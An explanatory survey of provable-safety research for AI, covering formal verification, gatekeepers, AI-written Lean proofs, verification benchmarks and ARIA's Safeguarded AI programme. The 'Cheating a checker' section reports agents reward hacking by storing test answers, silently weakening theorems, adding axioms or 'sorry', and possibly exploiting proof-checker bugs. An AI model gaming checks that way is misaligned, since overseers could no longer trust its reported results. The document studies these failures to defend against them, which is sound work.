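# Early milestones and feedback in provable-safety research for AI

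## What does provable-safety research try to guarantee?

Provable-safety researchers try to prove mathematically that an AI system stays within stated safety limits. Since 2024 much of this work has been called guaranteed-safe AI, a family of research agendas that seek quantitative safety guarantees, such as an upper bound on the chance of a given harm. The methods come from formal verification, a branch of computer science that took shape in the 1980s. By 2000, engineers were routinely using automatic provers to check chip designs, according to *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a highly capable AI system acting in the open world, and researchers differ in how much of that goal they pursue.

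### A proof about a very small program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property in every case the model covers. A tiny function is enough to show how this differs from testing. It takes a whole number and drops the minus sign, if there is one:

```
absolute(x):
    if x < 0: return -x
    else:     return x
```

The goal is to prove that the result is never negative. A precise statement like this of what a system must or must not do is called a specification. A tester would try 5, −5, 0 and a few million random numbers, and would probably find nothing wrong. But a 64-bit whole number can take about 18 billion billion values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

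A proof that an absolute-value function never returns a negative number can be correct for all whole numbers but wrong for the numbers a real machine uses. The proof has two cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x is below zero, it returns −x, which is positive. But signed 64-bit numbers run from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so the lowest has no positive counterpart, and negating it in the usual machine arithmetic gives the same negative number back. Random testing would almost certainly miss that input, though a tester who knew to try the extremes would catch it. Anyone attempting the proof with machine arithmetic would get stuck on the second case, at exactly the input that fails.

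The first proof was valid, but it described the wrong arithmetic. The specification is also too weak. It requires only that the output never be negative, so a function that returned 0 for every input would satisfy it.

David Dalrymple applies the same contrast to AI models in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which he wrote as the first director of a research programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He points out that an evaluation tests a model on a finite set of questions and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. A red team, a group of people or AI systems assigned to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it, searches with more ingenuity but cannot try everything either. Both methods can reveal problems, but finding none gives little confidence about the prompts nobody tried, and users who build programs around a model enlarge the untested space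 further. RESI, a new nonprofit whose initials stand for the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, likewise says that testing finds failures but cannot establish that whole classes of them are absent. Dalrymple would prefer a statement that, for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p.

### World model, specification and verifier

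In May 2024 seventeen researchers, among them Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a common three-part framework for this work. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model. Ideally it produces a proof certificate, which establishes that the system meets the specification. A simple program can check the certificate with far less computation than it takes to find one.

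The function above needed no world model beyond a description of arithmetic, because its specification concerned only inputs and outputs. Dalrymple notes that such specifications capture some useful properties of AI systems, such as resistance to slightly altered inputs, but not physical safety. Guaranteeing physical safety requires describing how the outputs affect the world.

Suppose the specification for a water tank is that its temperature never exceeds 80 degrees. In the world model, the water warms by at most 4 degrees a minute when the heater is on and does not warm when it is off. The system consists of a controller, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, and a switch. Once a minute, the controller sends an "on" or "off" command for the heater, and the switch blocks "on" whenever the water is above 76 degrees.

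The verifier uses a short proof by induction that does not depend on the neural network. Suppose the water is at or below 80 now. If it is at or below 76, a minute of heating brings it to 80 at most. If it is between 76 and 80, the heater stays off and the water gets no warmer. Either way, it is at or below 80 a minute later, and therefore at every later minute.

Real cases are much harder, and the 2024 framework grades each component by how much safety it would buy.

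| Component | Bottom of the scale | Further up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | No explicit model; knowledge of the world sits in the training data | A trained black-box simulator; then causal models that human experts have fully audited; then models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | No reliance on a particular model: safety in all possible worlds |
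| Specification (levels 0 to 7) | None | Partial specifications, which people may write by hand or derive with the help of machine learning | A complete encoding of what people might want in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Increasingly systematic testing; then estimates that converge on the right answer; then sound bounds on a probability | A full formal proof |

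The scales are independent, so a flawless proof can rest on a poor model. Level 10 verification against a black-box simulator would prove something about the simulator, but not necessarily about the real world. Not all of the framework's proponents insisted on the highest levels. Dalrymple's programme aimed for verifier levels 7 to 9, which include methods whose estimates are correct only in the limit, provided those methods also train against an adversary.

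### What a guarantee says

A guarantee is a conditional statement. In its general form it reads:

*If the world model W and the assumptions A hold, then the probability that the system violates specification S within time T is at most ε.*

For the tank, ε is zero and T is unlimited. Suppose instead that the warming rules can fail, with a probability of at most one in a million in any given minute. Adding up the minutes gives a chance of overheating of at most 0.14 percent over a day and 53 percent over a year. The yearly bound is still true, but it is nearly useless. A reader therefore needs ε, T and the list of assumptions to judge any such guarantee.

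The proof also does not predict the temperature. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of projects for the field, Omohundro stresses that such proofs set bounds on a system's possible behaviour, rather than simulating it, and show that everything within those bounds is safe. Randomness in hardware or a messy environment therefore does not by itself defeat the method, but it does widen the bounds, and bounds that are too wide prove nothing useful.

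If someone installs a stronger heater, the theorem about the tank remains true, but the water overheats. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to guarantee what it is supposed to. For the tank, that includes the 4-degree limit, the thermometer, the switch, the choice of 80 as the dangerous temperature, and whatever checked the induction. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a web page on the risks of superintelligence, argues from this gap between model and world that a literal proof of a superintelligence's good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle.

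The trusted base does not include whoever found the proof. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, whose checker is 300 lines of Python code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People and AI systems now write most formal proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which also rely on a small checking core. An untrustworthy AI can therefore search for a proof, because the checker will reject it if it is wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule is that AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker.

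The same division of labour works for physical systems. Ammann's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which replaced Dalrymple's, gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a certificate. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, rather like its stored energy. If that number falls along every possible path, the system must settle down. Finding such a function by hand isn't feasible for a power grid run by a neural network, but a second neural network can learn one, and a small checker can then confirm that it has the required property.

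Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so humans have to read these carefully. Dalrymple had already asked for teams of people to audit the world models, which he called the "root of trust". Even if the checker rejects every false proof, an AI might still help to write a specification with a gap in it.

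### The gatekeeper

The switch on the water tank is a simple gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system's output take effect only if it passes a formal check. A gatekeeper replaces the intractable problem of predicting what a neural network will do with the easier one of checking whether a particular action or controller is acceptable. Omohundro writes that an AI "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting" unless it can provide a program or control policy together with a proof that it meets the safety requirements.

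Dalrymple wanted AI to build most of the gatekeeper. In his design, one set of models works with human experts to write the world model and the specifications. A second set searches for proofs that bound the probability of harm, and a formally verified checker checks those proofs. A training process then turns a powerful model into a network whose behaviour is easier to verify, and only that network is deployed. Ammann describes a related arrangement for systems in operation, in which a certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor that watches for trouble, and a simpler backup controller. The monitor matters because observations that do not fit the world model may mean the guarantee no longer holds.

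According to *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of safety research, a gatekeeper does not require extracting what an AI secretly knows, but it does require solving the problem of ontology. Roughly, this means the terms in the formal model must match the things people care about.

### Who wants what

Tegmark and Omohundro have the broadest aim. In Tegmark (2023), *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given that December, "provable" means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not that a judge could be persuaded. Their basic unit is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. They would add "provably compliant hardware", which would run only such code, and "provable contracts", which are secure devices that check a rule before a drone takes off or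 a DNA synthesiser starts. Further contracts would govern how people may change the rules, for example by a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect to reach provable safety in stages. AI systems would first discover useful algorithms by whatever opaque means work best. Other AI systems would then turn these into proof-carrying code, either by writing it directly or by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internals of a neural network compute. Finally, a global industry standard would restrict powerful hardware to running code that carries a proof. Most of what people deploy would not be neural networks, since Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify. They call this view controversial, but argue that neural networks owe their power to the way they learn, so an algorithm, once found, should run just as well when written as ordinary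 software. Much of the plan depends on the conjecture that everything a large model has learned can be written out in this way.

To illustrate the purpose of these safeguards, they describe a hypothetical terrorist group that has an AI design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it by drone. The design software, the chips it runs on, the synthesiser and the drone would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any of these points. They would apply the safeguards first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories and supply chains that produce them.

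Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in their paper's subtitle. They base the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, they argue, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. But the theorem doesn't limit the proof's length, so the argument better explains why a proof is desirable than whether it is achievable. A safe system's proof could be too long for anyone to write down, and failure to find a proof is not evidence of a flaw.

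Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has also argued for proof-carrying code, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite his argument in support of their own. Dalrymple's goal was almost as ambitious as theirs, but he proposed to reach it through particular applications. He hoped for an international agreement to use the strongest AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and to use those systems to defend against rogue AI, all in under 15 years. Ammann now thinks such an agreement is less likely to come in time. Her version of the programme uses AI to work on verified software, hardware and infrastructure, so that society can better withstand the effects of powerful AI.

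Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating whether another system's proposed action would cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the theory, arguing that training can reward accuracy and honesty and that deceptive predictors are exponentially rare. Because the hoped-for guarantee concerns the predictor itself, the paper has to answer the objection that a model may not report what it knows, a problem that a gatekeeper avoids.

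### From the water tank to the open world

The water tank is a bounded domain, a setting whose states, actions and harms people can describe well enough to reason about formally. In the general case, the safety guarantee would apply to a highly capable AI system acting across the open world. The world model would have to cover whatever the system might affect, including people, institutions and other AI systems. The specification would have to exclude harms that nobody has thought to list. The verifier would have to handle systems and plans far larger than any verified so far.

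An intelligent adversary makes each of these harder. Omohundro gives the example of steel beams. Engineers have good models of how steel bends, but someone who tampers with how the beams are made can cause them to fail in ways the models exclude. A formal model for an adversarial world has to include attacks on its own assumptions.

No one can inspect a finished system of this kind, so anyone deciding whether to fund the work or rely on it can judge it only by milestones, which are checkable results short of the general case. Proponents have suggested many. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with requirements that are easy to write down, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, and leave formalising "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. Ammann sorts progress by scope, or the kinds of system that formal methods can describe, and by scale, or how close a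 verified product comes to real use under real attack. When a critic objected that such goals fell well short of controlling superhuman AI, Omohundro answered that they were modest only for an initial stage, which was needed to build the later ones.

Goldhaber and Omohundro make the most compact proposal, a mechanical lock with a proof that no one can pick it. The proof would need a formal model of the metal parts and of everything a lock-picker might do with them. Anyone with a set of picks could then test the proof by trying to pick the lock.

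## What feedback does a proof effort receive, and how quickly?

Most mistakes in a proof effort come to light before anyone attacks or uses the finished system. A proof checker responds in seconds or minutes, and a search for counterexamples often takes less than an hour. People can test a specification before the program exists. Benchmarks compare whole methods every few months. Attackers and users usually come last, and they are mostly the ones who discover whether the model matches the real world. A lock-picker, for example, could refute a proof about a lock in an afternoon, but only after someone had written the proof and built the lock.

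### Propose, check, retry

An AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, gets the fastest feedback from the checking core of a proof assistant. The agent writes a proof, and the checker either accepts it or reports which step failed and what remains to be shown at that point. The agent then tries again. According to *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 account by a researcher at the software-verification company Galois, people find the strictness of the proof assistant Lean arduous, but it may be part of why agents do well. Every rejection comes with detailed information about the error, and after a wrong guess the agent only has to make another attempt.

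In February 2026 a developer of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, watched an agent write a 7,800-line proof in about four days. The same developer had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the agent sometimes worked unattended for hours and finished whole parts of the proof, but got stuck in a few places until the developer explained the reasoning in plain language.

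In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the loop on 2,012 problems from mathematics and program verification. Eureka is a public proving service that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with no special training for proofs. It proved 83 percent of the problems on the first run and 94 percent after restarts from saved work. Restarts mattered more on 24 competition problems, most of them very hard, where the first recorded runs proved 5 and later runs brought the total to 22. The median solved problem took 40 minutes, including failed attempts, and the whole evaluation would have cost $307 at the model's list prices. Lean's checking took only 9 percent of the running time and the model's own output took 86 percent, so a faster checker would save little time.

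This loop exposes invalid reasoning but little else. The Galois researcher's rarest and most time-consuming problems were conceptual mistakes that produced no error message. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into the comments and later treated those comments as correct. More than 60 percent of the code was definitions, and Lean cannot check whether a definition captures the right idea. The researcher trusted the theorems but guessed that the project had taken longer with the agent than it would have by hand.

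### The proofs of autumn 2026

A year later AI was finding some of the hardest proofs in mathematics. *FLT* (2026) reported that an internal Anthropic model had completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. The report appeared on Xena, the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on a Lean proof of the same theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Seven specialists in formal mathematics responded in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". They were also deeply worried about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, which they thought could do lasting damage.

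On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could have read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day after its release.

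They could do so because they had very little to read. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

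When experts agree on a precise statement to prove, finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle, but few software projects start with such a statement. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) predicted that as verification becomes automatic, the challenge will move to defining the specification correctly.

### Cheating a checker

Systems that work towards a score sometimes raise it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Test suites are vulnerable to this. A sorting program tested on five lists can pass by storing the five answers. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, hid the unit tests from their models for this reason. A theorem about sorting covers every list, so a program that only stores five answers fails it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple makes the same argument for using a trusted checker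 to train AI models.

An agent can still produce a valid proof that is worthless because the theorem is vacuous. For example, a theorem that a program returns the correct result for every number that is both positive and negative is true of any program, because there are no such numbers. Bursuc and colleagues used one language model to translate specifications between programming languages and another to catch translations that had replaced a demanding condition with the word "true".

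An agent may also prove less than the task required. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Or the proof may rely on an extra axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An agent can skip the difficult part of a theorem by adding it as an axiom, which takes one line, or by writing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

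A mismatch between theorem and claim can arise without any cheating. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard, who looked at 290 of OpenAI's October theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard advises that AI-written Lean carries an important signal, but only after some tests.

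Software can test for changed theorems and hidden axioms. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) required each theorem to match the original byte for byte and allowed no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They then rechecked every accepted proof in a fresh copy of the project. Eureka applies similar rules. But these checks don't detect a theorem that was vacuous in the original.

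### Counterexamples

When an agent cannot prove a theorem, the theorem may be hard or it may be false. A counterexample shows that it is false, as the lowest signed 64-bit integer does for the claim that a 64-bit absolute-value function is correct for every input. Ganguly and colleagues found that Eureka refuted ten program-verification tasks from published benchmarks that it had failed to prove. One of the theorems was missing a necessary condition on the inputs. The ten runs took a median of 14 minutes and cost 26 cents in total.

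Eureka could not prove 96 of 450 problems about random processes, and an hour's search on each refuted only two. The other 94 may well be true and hard to prove, but failing to refute them does not establish that.

A counterexample shows that the program and the specification disagree, but not which one is wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programming, and had Claude try to write programs and prove them correct against the benchmark's specifications. Claude reported 48 tasks as impossible and attributed 42 of those to faults in the specification.

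If a theorem is true but too weak, no counterexample exists.

### An empty list is always in order

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order: for any positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]. This program meets it:

```
sort(list):
    return []
```

Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but omits the requirement that it contain the same elements as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Lean would accept a very short proof of this, and a search for counterexamples would run forever without finding one.

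Someone therefore has to test the specification itself. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a way to do this using only sample inputs and their correct outputs, without a program. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct outputs, and complete if it also rejects wrong ones. The tester creates wrong outputs by altering, or mutating, the correct ones, and the completeness score is the share of these mutated outputs that the specification rejects.

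The table applies this test to three versions of the sorting specification.

| Input | Output | In order | In order, same set of values | In order, each value as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [3, 1, 2] | [2, 1, 3] | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 2] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
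| [3, 1, 2] | [] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 3] | [1, 3] | accepts | accepts | rejects |

On the input [3, 1, 2], the specification that checks only order rejects one of the four wrong outputs and scores 25 percent. Requiring the output to have the same set of values as the input raises the score to 100 percent, but that specification is still wrong because it allows a function to drop repeated values. A tester would notice this only by trying a list with a repeated value. Lahiri therefore wants mutations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make. The method also depends on someone knowing the correct outputs, which is easy for sorting but much harder for a requirement such as "cause no serious harm".

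Experts overlook the same kind of gap. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed the specification by also requiring every shared element to appear in the result. Automated tests on the full collection found three specifications with the wrong label and two that were inconsistent.

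The CLEVER audit suggests that such errors are common. CLEVER contains 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with a plain-language description and a human-written specification. Sosso and colleagues had three AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, write their own specifications from the descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to CLEVER's. When a proof failed, the agents had to explain why. The audit found 80 of the 161 original specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all 80 findings.

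The most common mistake was to write "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". For example, suppose a function should return the largest number in a list if the list is not empty. With "and" instead of "if", the specification requires the list not to be empty, which no program can ensure. An earlier effort that tested CLEVER's specifications on automatically generated inputs had flagged only 18 of the 161 problems.

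Writing programs and proving them correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For most of the others, the agents proved a program correct against the wrong requirement; Claude did so 34 times. A finished proof is therefore weak evidence that the specification was right. Comparing two specifications written by different authors worked better, but it can also miss flaws. CLEVER's rule counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them, so any two that no program can satisfy will pass.

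### What did the user mean?

In 13 more of CLEVER's problems, the specification was sound but the description also allowed another sensible reading, and a proof can't show which one was intended. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. For example, someone who asks a program to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that occurs twice. A human programmer would ask which one the user meant, but a language model will often just pick one.

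Lahiri's remedy is intent formalization, the automatic translation of informal wishes into specifications that a machine can check. These specifications can be partial, and a few example inputs and outputs may be enough to resolve an ambiguity. Programmers can also write assertions that the computer checks whenever the program runs, or logical conditions that a verifier proves for every input. The most complete specifications are written in special-purpose languages, and a tool can generate a correct program from them.

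According to Lahiri, validating the result is the hard part because only the user can say what they want. An experimental system called TiCoder tries to limit how much it asks the user. It has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and asks the user about those. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and TiCoder can't ask about behaviour that all the candidate programs share.

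Researchers disagree about how serious the specification problem is. Kleppmann expects AI to help translate between plain and formal language, and considers the loss of some subtleties a manageable risk. CLEVER offers some support for his view. People wrote the flawed specifications there, whereas the audit found bugs in only two of the 161 specifications that Claude wrote once it had some guidance. That count relies on the agents' own verdicts, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts and found them reliable. Lahiri stresses how little of this work has been applied outside benchmarks. Real software has concurrency, side effects and complicated dependencies, and there is no standard way to specify what an event handler or a machine-learning pipeline should achieve.

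### Benchmarks of verified code

A benchmark tests a method on hundreds of problems and shows which kinds the method fails to solve. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, published by far the largest benchmark for verified code, with 12,504 specifications. In the task, which they named vericoding, a model receives a specification and has to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. On most tasks, the model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages between them. The success rates were 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, pass routine steps to an automatic solver, while Lean leaves more of the work to whoever writes the proof. The problem sets also differed, so the rates do not measure the languages alone.

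Progress was quick before then and has been quick since. Bursuc and colleagues report that language models' success rate at pure verification in Dafny, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, rose from 68 to 96 percent in the year before their paper. DafnyBench, an older benchmark, tests a task of this kind, in which models receive a finished program and add only the hints that the solver needs. *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7 percent on it with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

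The next table compares early and later scores on five other benchmarks. VERINA and CLEVER use Lean and also test whether models can write specifications. *AlgoVeri* (2026) uses the same classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. NTP4VC collects the individual statements that existing verification projects had to prove, and VeriContest uses programming-contest problems in Rust.

| Benchmark | The model receives | The model writes | Early score | Later score |
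|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER (161 problems) | Description | Specification, program, proof | 1 problem | 59 problems (Sosso and colleagues) |
| VERINA, proof task (189) | Specification, program | Proof | At most 24.3% | 188 tasks, and a refutation of the other (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| AlgoVeri in Lean (77) | Specification | Program, proof | At most 23.4% | All 77 (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| NTP4VC (600) | Specification, program | Proof | At most 3.0% | 585 proofs and 9 refutations (Ganguly and colleagues) |
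| VeriContest, proof task (1,007, including 61 extra problems) | Specification, program | Proof | 13.95% | All 1,007 (Serbanuta and colleagues) |

Better models account for only part of these gains. In the first VeriContest evaluation, GPT-5.5 had one attempt at a Verus proof. Five months after the benchmark appeared, Serbanuta and colleagues translated the problems into Lean, let Claude Opus 5.5 experiment freely, and allowed 40 official checks per theorem. Of the 1,325 theorems, 944 passed on the first check and none took more than seven. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. They also gave the same model the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on only one.

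The scores for writing specifications are harder to interpret. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program 92 percent of the time but an acceptable specification only 48 percent of the time, and it produced the specification, program and proof together for 5 percent of the problems. Serbanuta and colleagues attempted only the proof task, but they still had to restate every specification in a new form. They tested the restatements on VeriContest's own correct and mutated cases, and this worked for 658 of the 1,007 restatements. AI agents reviewed the rest, in some cases only a sample, and found no errors.

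The official CLEVER score of 59 understates what the models can do, because half of the reference specifications were wrong. Sosso and colleagues also let Claude work from its own specifications, accepted any defensible reading of the description, and excluded four problems that nobody could solve as written. Claude then succeeded on 96 percent.

Many of these benchmarks can no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), several systems got the maximum score on a 100-task subset of VeriSoftBench's 500 tasks. The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol at its low-effort setting solved all 100 tasks in one agent program and 67 in another.

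High scores are also weak evidence of performance on large programs. *P³* (2026) points out that VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri mostly test one short function at a time, whereas in real software several functions share data and must keep it consistent. Its own benchmark takes tasks from 108 open-source libraries. *AutoSpec* (2026) translates existing Rust programs into Lean mechanically, because a language model might change their meaning. AxDafny converts its verified programs to Python and runs them on the original contest tests, which would have caught the empty list. If a program passes the proof but fails a test, the specification is bad or the translation is faulty.

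### Attacks and experience in use

Outside attackers can find errors in the hardware, the compiler or whatever the formal model leaves out, but only once there is a system to attack. People have already tested proof checkers this way. For years they found very few serious bugs in Lean's checking core. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and a burst of bugs turned up in Lean and other proof assistants. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent do this without being told to try.

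The bugs prompted improvements within months. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

Using a system can reveal harms that no specification mentioned, but only after they have happened, and this can take a long time. Bursuc and colleagues cite a security flaw in Bash, a standard Unix program, that went unnoticed for 25 years. Feedback usually comes sooner for software than for physical infrastructure. Dalrymple gave this as one of the reasons when ARIA widened its programme in November 2025 from the control of physical systems to software and hardware.

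## What milestones did the largest public programme set, and what became of them?

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in early 2024 with *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, which promised £59 million over four years. ARIA planned to give an AI system control of something physical, such as part of a power grid, and have a gatekeeper keep it within proven limits. By the spring of 2026, ARIA had cancelled both large funding phases leading to that goal and had turned to cybersecurity. It has not yet named the teams for the new work.

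### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple built the first thesis around the objections he expected. Some sceptics say that real-world safety is too hard for anyone to define in formal terms. He planned to answer them with a common modelling language and supporting software that would let experts who are not mathematicians describe a power grid or an epidemic. The models would also have to fit together, so that a lockdown in the epidemic model would change electricity demand in the grid model.

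Other sceptics accept this but doubt that an AI system trained to satisfy such a specification could compete economically. For them he planned a machine-learning project that would train a controller for some complex system in simulation and prove a bound on the controller's chance of causing harm. The controller would also have to perform better than uncertified ones and cope better when things went wrong. He planned to answer those who thought no organisation would use such a system with an example of one that did.

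The thesis includes a sample specification:

*P(someone is harmed under the AI controller who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000*

The verifier checks this requirement by running the world model twice with the same chance events, once with the controller and once without, and counting only the harms that the controller adds. A controller that merely failed to prevent a blackout would not violate the requirement.

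Dalrymple wanted to try this on problems that are hard because they have many interacting parts. He ruled out those where the science is unsettled or small errors grow until prediction fails. Each problem had to come in sizes from nearly trivial to larger than anyone can handle today. It also needed an existing method to beat, and full deployment had to be worth billions of pounds. Balancing the electricity grid fitted well. It cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA, so even a small improvement would save a lot. Other candidates were supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

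In August 2024 ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot teams, which were to interview users, collect data, write models and specifications by hand, and find a credible route to deployment. Two to four teams would then share a little over £8 million to build products, and the stretch goal was for an operator to be using one by 2028. ARIA acknowledged that software suited a simplified gatekeeper very well, because the world model is implicit in the specification. But it left verified software out because its mission was to change what people think is possible, and it considered this path "already perceived to be possible and valuable".

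ARIA put £3.5 million into its opening call for theory. It planned a separate budget of £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces, with a decision after a year on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants.

The largest single award, £18 million, would go to one British non-profit organisation for the machine learning. In its call of April 2025 ARIA gave this organisation four jobs:

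- help experts write world models;
- draw correct conclusions from those models efficiently;
- verify that a proposed action or plan is safe;
- train controllers that hand over to a more cautious backup whenever verification fails.

Dalrymple wanted the work done behind strong security, because a method for making AI systems reliably satisfy any specification would also work for someone with a harmful one. ARIA therefore did not let companies or universities host the project directly, and it required a board devoted to the public interest. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources.

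ARIA reserved the right to fund none of the applicants. It also asked them to predict how much their own measures of success would improve over two years, including the part due to general progress in AI.

### From a power grid to an international agreement

A safer power grid would not by itself protect anyone from a rogue AI. Dalrymple's argument for why the demonstrations mattered beyond their own industries depends on a simple model from game theory. Two powers each choose whether to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, or to develop it in the mainstream way and race. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race without an accident is worth 1. His assumptions give these expected payoffs to each side:

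| | The other side accepts guarantees | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side accepts guarantees** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **This side races** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each side does best by doing what the other does, whether that is accepting guarantees or racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. An agreement can hold if each side expects the other to keep it.

The demonstrations were meant to change the powers' beliefs about how many years they would have to accept restrictions and how much of AI's economic value they would keep in the meantime. Dalrymple put their current beliefs at 30 years and 3 percent. On those figures, mutual restraint is worth about 0.23 to each side, less than the 0.28 from mutual racing, so neither would want an agreement. After a successful programme, their beliefs might shift to 13 years and 6 percent. Keeping an agreement would then be worth about 0.53 and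 breaking it about 0.50. The table uses his guess at the true figures after such a programme, 10 years and 17 percent.

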